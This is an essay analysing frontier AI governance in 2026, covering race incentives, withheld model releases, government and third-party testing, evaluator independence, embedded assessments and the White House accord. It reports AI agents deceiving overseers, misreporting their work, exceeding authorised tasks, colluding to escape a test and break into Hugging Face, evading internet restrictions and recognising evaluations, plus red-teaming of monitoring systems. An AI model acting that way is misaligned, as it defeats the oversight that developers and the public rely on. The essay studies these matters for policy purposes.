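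Suitable minimum standards for both the developer and the specialist can raise safety and leave both companies better off. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only part of the revenue that work brings in, so both do too little. With the standards in place, the developer can count on the specialist to do its share, which makes it worthwhile for the developer to do more as well.

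The model has no competing developers and no catastrophe, and its companies care about safety only because it affects revenue. We therefore can't use it to decide how strict a rule on dangerous AI models should be. As in Gan's race, though, companies may gain from a rule that takes away choices they would each have made on their own.

### Why a developer may ask for regulation

A shared speed limit can greatly benefit the developers it restrains. By Gan's payoff formula, when racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, each developer's expected payoff is about 3.3 times as high under the limit as in the race. The payoff comes more than four years later but is far more likely to come at all. At a 25% risk, the gain is only about a fifth. In both cases, each developer would do better still by breaking the limit while the others obeyed it, so a promise to follow it would not hold. A self-interested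 developer therefore has reason to want the limit enforced on everyone.

Anthropic's chief executive has taken a similar position. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic immediately committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. He wrote that the second step, which includes limits on the rate of AI progress, needed coordination across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei asked for a law with speed limits.

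The second essay recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor. A company accepting 14 days alone but wanting at least 60 for everyone is what we would expect from Gan's formula, though one example can't confirm it.

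Competitors may also need a public rule for legal reasons, because antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing among themselves to pause (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed a federal framework but wrote that companies need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to begin.

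Critics suspect that leading developers simply want to protect their position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that costly rules would protect large companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that binds everyone equally can also keep the leader ahead. Gan's model cannot settle this dispute because it does not allow newcomers to enter the race.

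Some of Amodei's other requests don't fit the critics' explanation well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have complied with AI legislation (the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that wanted regulation mainly as a shield would ask for the opposite. Commercial advantage could still be one of several motives, and a law could favour Anthropic without shielding it in these ways.

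### Two models that developers held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a powerful model although no law required it. Commercial prudence is enough reason for a company to withhold a product that would harm its own customers or reputation, but it gives the company less reason to prevent harm to strangers. Asking who would have suffered from the release and what the developer lost by delaying it therefore helps show whether the developer shares the public's goals.

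Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not offer it to the public. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, the model was so good at finding unknown software flaws that general access would have put every major operating system and browser at risk. Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, as Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers could exploit it.

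Amodei later said that Anthropic had planned the release for February but delayed wide access to Mythos by four months to build safeguards (reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак*, 2026). He also wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*).

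If that is right, Anthropic accepted a real loss to prevent harm that would have fallen largely on other companies and their users. That is good evidence that it shares a goal with the public, but the estimate of the loss is Anthropic's own. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued that a shortage of compute probably also influenced the decision, since Anthropic could reserve its capacity for its most valuable business customers. Big Technology asked whether talk of danger had become a way to advertise a model's power.

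Mowshowitz believed the warnings because Anthropic had demonstrated many of the flaws and because large technology and security companies were cooperating. He argued that a false claim would soon have backfired. This is a reasonable argument that the danger was real, but it doesn't show why Anthropic restricted the model. A company short of compute would have given up less by restricting it, and could also expect blame if criminals used it for a wave of break-ins. Anthropic seems likely to have acted out of both concern for safety and commercial prudence.

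Prudence alone more easily explains OpenAI's decision on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more likely than its predecessor to deceive, and in some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits.

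Few customers would want an agent that misreports its work and uses outside tools without permission, however persistent it is. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, and another scandal would have been expensive. In July its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 20 September, another research model got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

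Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably also did little harm to OpenAI's business, because the company had plenty of other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models the week before. This doesn't show that OpenAI's concern was insincere. But the public and the company both wanted a model that stays within its instructions, so the case is little guide to what OpenAI would do if safety and profit conflicted.

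Both companies held back a release, but Gan's model is about the speed of research. A developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, and OpenAI planned to keep refining the model behind Astra. Pauses in training are therefore a closer test of Gan's model. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the pause in training GPT-6 Astra lasted a little more than two weeks, and in September that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

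These pauses show that developers will sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals, at least for a few weeks. It is hard to judge how much they gave up. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and that Anthropic's new models had reached customers in September and November as usual. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds were due to buy the stock that day, which may explain part of the rise, but there was no sign that investors thought the delay would cost the company much.

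## Conflicts over access, testing time and publication

A company that decides not to release a model can keep its reasons private. Once it lets outsiders test a model, it has to agree with them on which version they test, how long they have access to it, what else they may see and what they may publish.

### The American and British agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Its successor, CAISI, renegotiated both agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, which meant all five major American labs were taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

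By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST expects the agreements to encourage "voluntary product improvements", but it did not say how many tests had led a developer to change or delay a model. The number of evaluations is good evidence that developers cooperate, but we can infer little from it about whether the tests make models safer.

The British institute had trouble getting access to models at first. At the November 2023 summit, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that companies were pressing the institute to explain what tests it planned, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April, Politico reported that several leading developers had still not given the institute pre-release access to their models. The developers had agreed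 to testing in general before anyone settled the details that would slow them down or require them to share confidential information.

Access improved later that year. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In July 2025 the British government and OpenAI signed a memorandum to increase the sharing of technical information with UK AISI, but it is not legally binding.

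### Which model, and how early

Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. A finished chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, and testers who see only refusals can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge to answer. This matters because attackers often find ways past the refusals. Testers also need the finished version to see how well its safeguards work.

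A powerful model without safeguards is one of the worst things a developer could have stolen, since a thief could misuse it immediately. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's staff in the tests, and a task force of national-security specialists from several agencies regularly gives feedback. Each agency brings useful knowledge but is also another organisation the developer has to trust.

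Timing involves a similar trade-off. Testing an early version gives the testers more time, but the developer may still change the model before release. Testing the final version covers what the public will use, but leaves little time because the developer is nearly ready to launch.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to look at early versions. It cites work by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, which suggests that signs of a hidden goal can appear during training and later disappear from view, so the released model may show no trace of them. It also cites measurements of OpenAI's o3 model during one stage of its training, when the rate at which its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

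Testing versions saved during training could also ease the conflict over testing time. The tests can run while training continues, so they need not delay the release. A developer that will allow only 10 days between finishing a model and launching it might accept several weeks of testing before the model is finished. But it would have to give up some secrecy, because a thorough examination also requires access to its training methods. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that UK AISI published technical guidance in October 2026 on evaluation gaps that appear while developers train and test models.

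Some dangerous models are never meant for release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that did most to cause the July 2026 break-in as an internal research prototype it never intended to release. A test scheduled around a public launch would not have covered it. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but NIST does not say whether any were prototypes of this kind.

### What testers may see

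Developers worry that testers will leak their secrets by accident or take them to a new job at a competitor. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests models for several leading developers, had two security incidents in 2026. METR (2026) explained in *Update on Security at METR* that a researcher's app accidentally left a server open to the internet for several days in March. Someone stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems.

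METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information, though some sensitive model output was accessible in principle. The researcher whose server was exposed had no access to confidential data, which limited the damage. Even so, a developer could reasonably hesitate to send an unreleased model to an organisation that had recently faced two break-in attempts, one of them successful.

Testers could instead work in the developer's offices, on its computers. Charnock and colleagues argue that this allows deeper access at less risk, because the developer need not expose its systems over the internet and can control what leaves the building. However, evaluators on site may overhear conversations or see unrelated projects. Charnock and colleagues suggest separate rooms, logs of evaluators' activity, and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor. They point out that with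 strict enough rules, an evaluator might threaten trade secrets less than an employee, who may be free to leave for a rival at any time.

### Who may publish the results

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release, so publication is one of the few ways a bad result could hurt a developer. But the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why CAISI's reports on particular AI systems had suddenly stopped.

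The reason is not publicly known. Developers may have objected, but the office had also lost two directors since April, and its staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Any of these could have reduced its output.

Some work connected with the office is still published. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, released a test developed with CAISSI. Its 600 questions cover chemistry knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Scale ran the test on about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. But Scale published this work, and it does not replace a report on what officials found in a particular model before its release.

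The government has been even more secretive about its new testing framework. On 3 August 2026 the White House said that it had finished the voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework is for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House invited AI companies to review it (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*), but did not disclose the document, the measures it uses or when testing would begin.

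The framework was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or even say who took part. Sam Altman chose to reveal that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework, but it does not appear to have done so by early December.

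There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since models could learn the answers to public test questions during training, and details of a model's hacking skills might help criminals. These risks don't explain why the government withholds the basic rules, such as who sees the results and what happens when a model does badly. Without those rules, outsiders can't tell whether a model was tested or, if it passed, how hard the test was.

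Developers and regulators may both benefit from keeping test results secret. A developer avoids bad publicity, and officials avoid having to explain why they tested a model that later caused harm. The sharpest conflict over publication may therefore be between the partners and the public.

### Why an evaluator may soften its findings

Evaluators that are free to publish may hesitate to publish everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to confidential information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. Readers often can't tell whether a negative finding was softened or withheld.

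An evaluator that wants to examine a developer's next model needs that developer's goodwill. Because there are few leading developers, losing access to one could end a large part of the evaluator's work. The evaluator can protect its access without lying, by choosing a milder word, moving an awkward finding to the appendix, or dropping a criticism that the evidence only partly supports.

Evaluators can also depend on developers for money, but they can avoid this by finding other funding. METR does not take payment from the companies it assesses, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It still needs access to the companies' models, as does the UK AISI, which is funded by taxpayers.

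Developers also have reasons to work with strict evaluators. A developer that wants public trust gains little from an evaluator known to be lenient, and one that drops an evaluator after a harsh report invites suspicion. These incentives work only if outsiders can learn how strict the evaluator was and whether the developer dropped it.

There seems to be no public case of an AI evaluator changing a main conclusion to keep its access. The closest evidence is a footnote in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's (2026) report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They explain that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction.

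The footnote is good evidence that dependence can affect how evaluators present their findings, but it does not show that they left out anything important. Wijk and colleagues stand by their substantive claims, and evaluators with something serious to hide would be unlikely to have volunteered the footnote. The lack of other admissions is only weak evidence that softening is rare, because readers cannot tell a softened report from an honest report of mild problems.

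A better test would compare evaluators' private drafts with the published versions, or ask a second team that needs nothing from the developer to judge the same evidence. Nobody appears to have published either test.

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and new ways to pay for audits. These measures would reduce the influence of money and career prospects on evaluators, but would do less about their dependence on access, which will remain as long as the developer can choose not to invite them back.

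### Evaluators inside the company

In an **embedded assessment**, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. This lets them examine how the company uses and supervises its own AI models, which they could not learn by querying a model from outside. Evaluators had completed at least three such assessments by late October 2026.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | OpenAI, results published in October 2026 |
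|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One person from METR | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research | One person from METR and one from Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days on site | Three weeks |
| Subject | Part of the system for monitoring and securing the company's internal AI agents | The behaviour of AI agents in the Hugging Face break-in | The system for detecting misbehaviour by internal AI agents |

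Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In all three cases the developer chose to invite the evaluators.

#### One person at Anthropic

David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's defences to find weak points. *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available for questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of them seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work.

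Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within 24 hours. Charnock and colleagues note that METR described another as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That supports the case for working inside the company, although the judgement comes from METR, which did the work.

The exercise covered only part of the monitoring system. METR's published account does not mention a check on how Anthropic's staff handled alarms, which are useful only if someone responds to them. Few people could examine the evidence, even within METR. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, while some of his colleagues saw a redacted version.

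#### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation at OpenAI was planned to last two days. Wijk and colleagues arrived on 29 July and agreed with the company on seven questions, such as which models had taken part in the attack and whether they had tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour.

They also agreed that the investigators would not judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own inquiry or its plans for repairs. The investigators would also not look into how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. Readers could therefore learn much more from the report about what the agents did than about whether OpenAI had been careless.

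The main difficulty was the amount of evidence. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. For the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with records of about 285 agent runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300 runs.

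The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. Until the third visit, they believed that a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had held them to two days, the public would have received a less accurate account, and the investigators might not have known what they had missed.

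They also checked whether the company's selection was complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other evaluators who have to rely on a developer to choose the evidence could use similar checks.

Other limits remained:

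- The investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, although they could ask for data and speak to staff. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth.
- They had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time.

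Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had. OpenAI also supplied roughly $400,000 worth of computing for free. An evaluator with its own computers and a different company's model would have depended less on OpenAI, but it would have had to persuade OpenAI to let another developer's AI read its confidential records.

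### Who controls the report

OpenAI agreed from the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others.

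As a safeguard, the investigators stated at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe. They said it had not. If the company had insisted on hiding a major finding, readers would have learned from this statement that something was missing. Readers still have to trust the evaluator's judgement about what is important, and dependence on access might influence that judgement.

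OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets, and the investigators changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. This is a normal part of editing, and a company often has information that can correct a mistake. But a change of emphasis can also make a serious finding seem minor, and a reader who sees only the final version can't tell whether this happened.

#### What the companies have promised since

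In September, Amodei promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, including desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. Under his proposal, a developer could remove information that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, a security risk or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Altman later promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues.

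A promise like Amodei's leaves many details open. Charnock and colleagues set out a range of choices and recommend a starting point for each.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| How long do evaluators stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| What prompts a review, if evaluators do not stay continuously? | The developer's invitation, a schedule, an incident or major change, or an unannounced visit | A schedule, with extra reviews after incidents or major changes |
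| What does the public receive? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| What may the developer remove? | Any confidential information, or only narrowly defined sensitive information | Only the latter, with a note from the evaluator if the removal matters |
| Who hears about a serious problem? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or another oversight body, or the government | The senior employee, then the board or oversight body |

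In most of these choices, terms that make an assessment more informative also make a developer less willing to volunteer for it. A developer that picks the date can invite evaluators when it expects good results, so reviews by invitation may be too favorable. Unannounced visits avoid this problem, but they are expensive to arrange and harder for developers to accept.

#### The right to block a report

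One option is an exit clause, which lets the developer see the findings and then stop the evaluator from publishing them. It might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it could badly mislead the public. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in four. If developers block three of those four reports and none of the others, only one of the seven published reports (14%) shows serious problems, compared with 40% of all the assessments.

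Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer with such a clause should still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. In the invented case, readers would then know that three reports were missing and could suspect the reason. This would reduce the harm but not remove it, because a company could have blocked a report to protect a real secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend, however, that evaluators keep editorial control and that developers have no power to block the evaluators' findings.

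Developers have reason to fear that inviting evaluators in could create evidence for a future lawsuit. Courts can force companies to hand over reports by outside experts, as happened to the American bank Capital One after a data breach. A competitor that refuses evaluation has no such report to hand over, so the more careful company is at a disadvantage, as it would be if it slowed down alone.

#### When a developer ignores a warning

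An evaluator that discovers a serious danger may not want to wait three months for its next report. It could go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, who knows the company and can act quickly. But that person may have reasons to play down the problem, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy. The board has more authority, but its members may be slow to understand a technical warning. It also helps only if it is independent enough to overrule management.

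METR's account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure of this kind. Anthropic fixed serious flaws quickly, so the lack of a procedure apparently did no harm. Such a procedure matters most when the company disagrees with the evaluator or would lose a lot of money by acting on the warning, and neither was the case there.

Charnock and colleagues propose eventually letting evaluators take the most serious unresolved problems to a government body. This would link private evaluators to the public partner, which may otherwise know only what the evaluators publish. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary. After the export controls of June 2026, for example, Anthropic might hesitate to let evaluators report directly to officials. The contract could limit such reports to cases like imminent safety threats or possible violations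 of the law, and name the agency that would receive them.

Evaluators may also be gaining bargaining power. METR took part in all three assessments, and few organisations are qualified to do this work, so a credible replacement would be hard to find. Amodei and Altman have also publicly promised to admit independent evaluators, which would make it embarrassing for either of them to send METR away after a critical report.

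## What written agreements leave undecided

Suppose a developer promises in writing to give a public institute access to its next model before release. The institute expects a month with the finished model, a second version without safeguards and an engineer to answer questions. The developer instead provides three days with an early version and an email address for questions. Both arrangements fit the written promise, and the developer gets to choose between them because it controls the model.

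A longer agreement would prevent this dispute but would not prevent later ones, because it would still be an incomplete contract. "Adequate testing", for example, is hard to define precisely enough for a court to decide whether it took place. Someone has to decide whatever the agreement leaves open. Economists call the right to do so **residual control**, and the partner who does the work often has it.

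### A contractor that cuts costs

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modelled what a private company does with residual control. Their main example is a government that pays a company a fixed price to run a prison. The contract describes the basic service but cannot anticipate every decision. The company may therefore be able to save money by hiring fewer or cheaper guards without breaking the contract, even though this can make the prison more dangerous.

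In the model, the contractor spends effort *e* on finding savings, with effort measured in money. This lowers its costs by *c*(*e*) and lowers the value of the service to the public by *b*(*e*). The contractor keeps the savings and does not pay for the lost quality, so it continues until a little more effort saves only as much as it costs:

*c*′(*e*) = 1

Here *c*′(*e*) is the extra saving from one more unit of effort. The best level for the two sides together also takes account of the extra loss of quality, *b*′(*e*):

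*c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) = 1

Suppose, for example, that *c* = 4√*e* and *b* = 2√*e*, in millions of dollars. Then *c*′(*e*) is 2/√*e*, which equals 1 when *e* = 4, so the contractor spends $4 million on finding savings. But *c*′(*e*) − *b*′(*e*) is 1/√*e*, which equals 1 when *e* = 1, so the public optimum is $1 million.

| In millions of dollars | Public optimum (*e* = 1) | Contractor's choice (*e* = 4) |
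|---|---|---|
| Savings, *c* | 4 | 8 |
| Cost of the effort, *e* | 1 | 4 |
| Contractor's gain, *c* − *e* | 3 | 4 |
| Public's loss of quality, *b* | 2 | 4 |
| Net gain, *c* − *b* − *e* | 1 | 0 |

The additional cuts earn the contractor 1 million and cost the public 2 million, which eliminates the net gain. The example differs from the paper in one respect, because Hart and colleagues assume that the damage from further cuts does not taper off. Setting *b* = *e* fits their assumption, leaves the two choices unchanged, and reduces the net gain from 2 million to 0.

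In this model, Hart and colleagues assume that the government can see the contractor's cuts but cannot prove them to an outsider such as a judge, so the two sides cannot write an enforceable contract about them. The problem arises even if the contractor hides nothing, so more transparency between the partners would not be enough to solve it.

The contractor can also work on improving the service, for example by finding a way to make the prison more secure. The contract does not cover such improvements, so the contractor has to negotiate extra payment for them. Hart and colleagues assume the two sides split the gain equally. Since the contractor gets only half of what an improvement is worth, it puts too little effort into finding them.

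A public employee running the same prison would need the government's permission to cut costs or improve the service, and might be replaced after suggesting the change. Public employees therefore make fewer damaging cuts, but they also have weaker incentives to find harmless savings and, usually, to improve the service. Hart and colleagues conclude that public provision is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and keeping the work in-house would sacrifice little improvement. In their model, private provision is always cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower.

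### When the government pays nothing

Hart and colleagues note that one can treat any regulation as an incomplete contract, so their reasoning extends beyond services a government buys. But most AI safety agreements differ from a prison contract in ways that change the result.

In Hart and colleagues' model, a prison company that finds an improvement can ask the government for more money. A developer that finds a better safeguard usually gets nothing for it from its public partner, and can only hope that customers will pay more or that its reputation will improve. The public partner also often cannot see what the developer has left out, whereas the government in the prison model knows that the company is using cheaper guards and can raise the issue when the contract comes up for renewal.

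On the other hand, the prison company in the model loses nothing when quality falls, while an AI developer often does. We can add this to the formula by letting *s* be the share of the lost quality that the developer bears itself. It then stops at

*c*′(*e*) − *s* · *b*′(*e*) = 1

If the developer in the invented example bears half the loss, it chooses *e* = 2.25 and the net gain is 0.75 million instead of 0. Partly shared goals thus preserve three quarters of the gain that would have been lost under the contractor's choice.

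The share is probably larger for dangers to the developer's own customers than for dangers to other people. Hart and colleagues argue that competition corrects a contractor's incentives if consumers buy the service themselves and can judge its quality. Few customers can judge whether a chatbot provides too much information about pathogens, and most would not pay extra for one that provides less.

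Governments also have less choice about who does the work than they do with prisons, which they can run themselves. None of the public partners described so far trains its own frontier models. Government staff can do the testing, and they have no profits to gain from skipping a difficult test, but bodies like UK AISI need the developer's permission.

### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is only a page long without its signatures. It calls for four layers of controls and audits at every company that trains and deploys frontier models. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text.

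| Layer | What it involves | What the company can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry, and preventing them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How strict the controls are and which results are acceptable |
| Internal team | Checking that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The team's size, budget and authority |
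| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work | Who does the audit, how long it takes and what the auditor may see |
| Committee of the board | Overseeing the controls, receiving reports from the teams and auditors, and ensuring that the company fixes problems | Whether a problem is serious enough to delay a model |

These layers could catch failures. An internal team may overlook a weakness in its own system, and an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder for managers to ignore. But a company could set up all four layers with an undemanding test, a cheap auditor and a committee that meets twice a year, and nothing in the text would clearly rule this out.

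Four omissions give the companies most of this freedom.

- **Penalties.** There are none, and no federal agency has the job of supervising compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.
- **A common test method.** Two companies can both announce a successful audit although one audit was much harder than the other.
- **Publication.** The companies do not have to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. An auditor could find that the controls had failed without customers ever hearing of it.
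- **Power over release.** Neither the auditor nor the government can hold back a model. The board committee is supposed to ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord does not require it to do so before the release.

The accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, which is why it leaves the race unchanged in Gan's model.

Some descriptions make the accord sound stricter than it is. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reported that the companies had committed to placing outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. The accord's text mentions only work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who might work entirely off-site. Amodei and Altman had promised employee-like access separately from the accord, so a company that kept its auditor off-site would not be breaking the accord.

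A former official at CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, objected to the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Companies' agreements with CFIUS must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The pact says the signatories "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, a statement the official argued nobody can prove false. The document uses "will" only when it refers to regular meetings about standards.

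This goes a little too far, because the signatories also wrote at the end that each company was "committed to doing this". That is a promise, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's broken public promise as deception. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, a former Google policy lead now at a Washington research centre, called this the main means of enforcement he knew of. But it would be much easier to show that a company had no auditor than to show that its controls were not "robust".

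### The first deadlines

The companies filled a few of the gaps nine weeks later. On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories' representatives, and the White House announced dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
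|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have "minimum internal standards" for those controls |
| | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the accord easier to check. A company without an external auditor on 1 January has missed a deadline, however "robust" is interpreted. By early December none of the deadlines had passed, so it was too soon to say whether the companies would meet them.

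However, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to negotiate a contract without knowing what it will be checking. A strict auditor hired this early could influence the standards, but a company could also choose an auditor that will accept whatever standards the company later adopts.

"Minimum internal standards" could mean a common minimum for all six companies or six separate ones. A company that writes its own minimum can set it at whatever it already does. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the signatories already had some of the accord's measures in some form, or had promised them earlier.

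A common standard would be more useful, but it could expose the companies to legal trouble. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm analysis, warns that the signatories' meetings about standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company that wants to leave a gap open can therefore credibly cite antitrust risk as a reason to move slowly.

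### Why the accord divided people

The accord's supporters mostly praised its flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the companies' freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence and expected audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from accident. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step", though as a signatory he had reason to praise it.

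Mehta gave two reasons to expect companies to comply without penalties. They need public trust to sell their products, and many of their employees, who see advanced models before anyone else, are worried. Both reasons are plausible, but trust depends on what the public can see. A company that only wants to appear safe can largely do so by announcing that it has hired an auditor.

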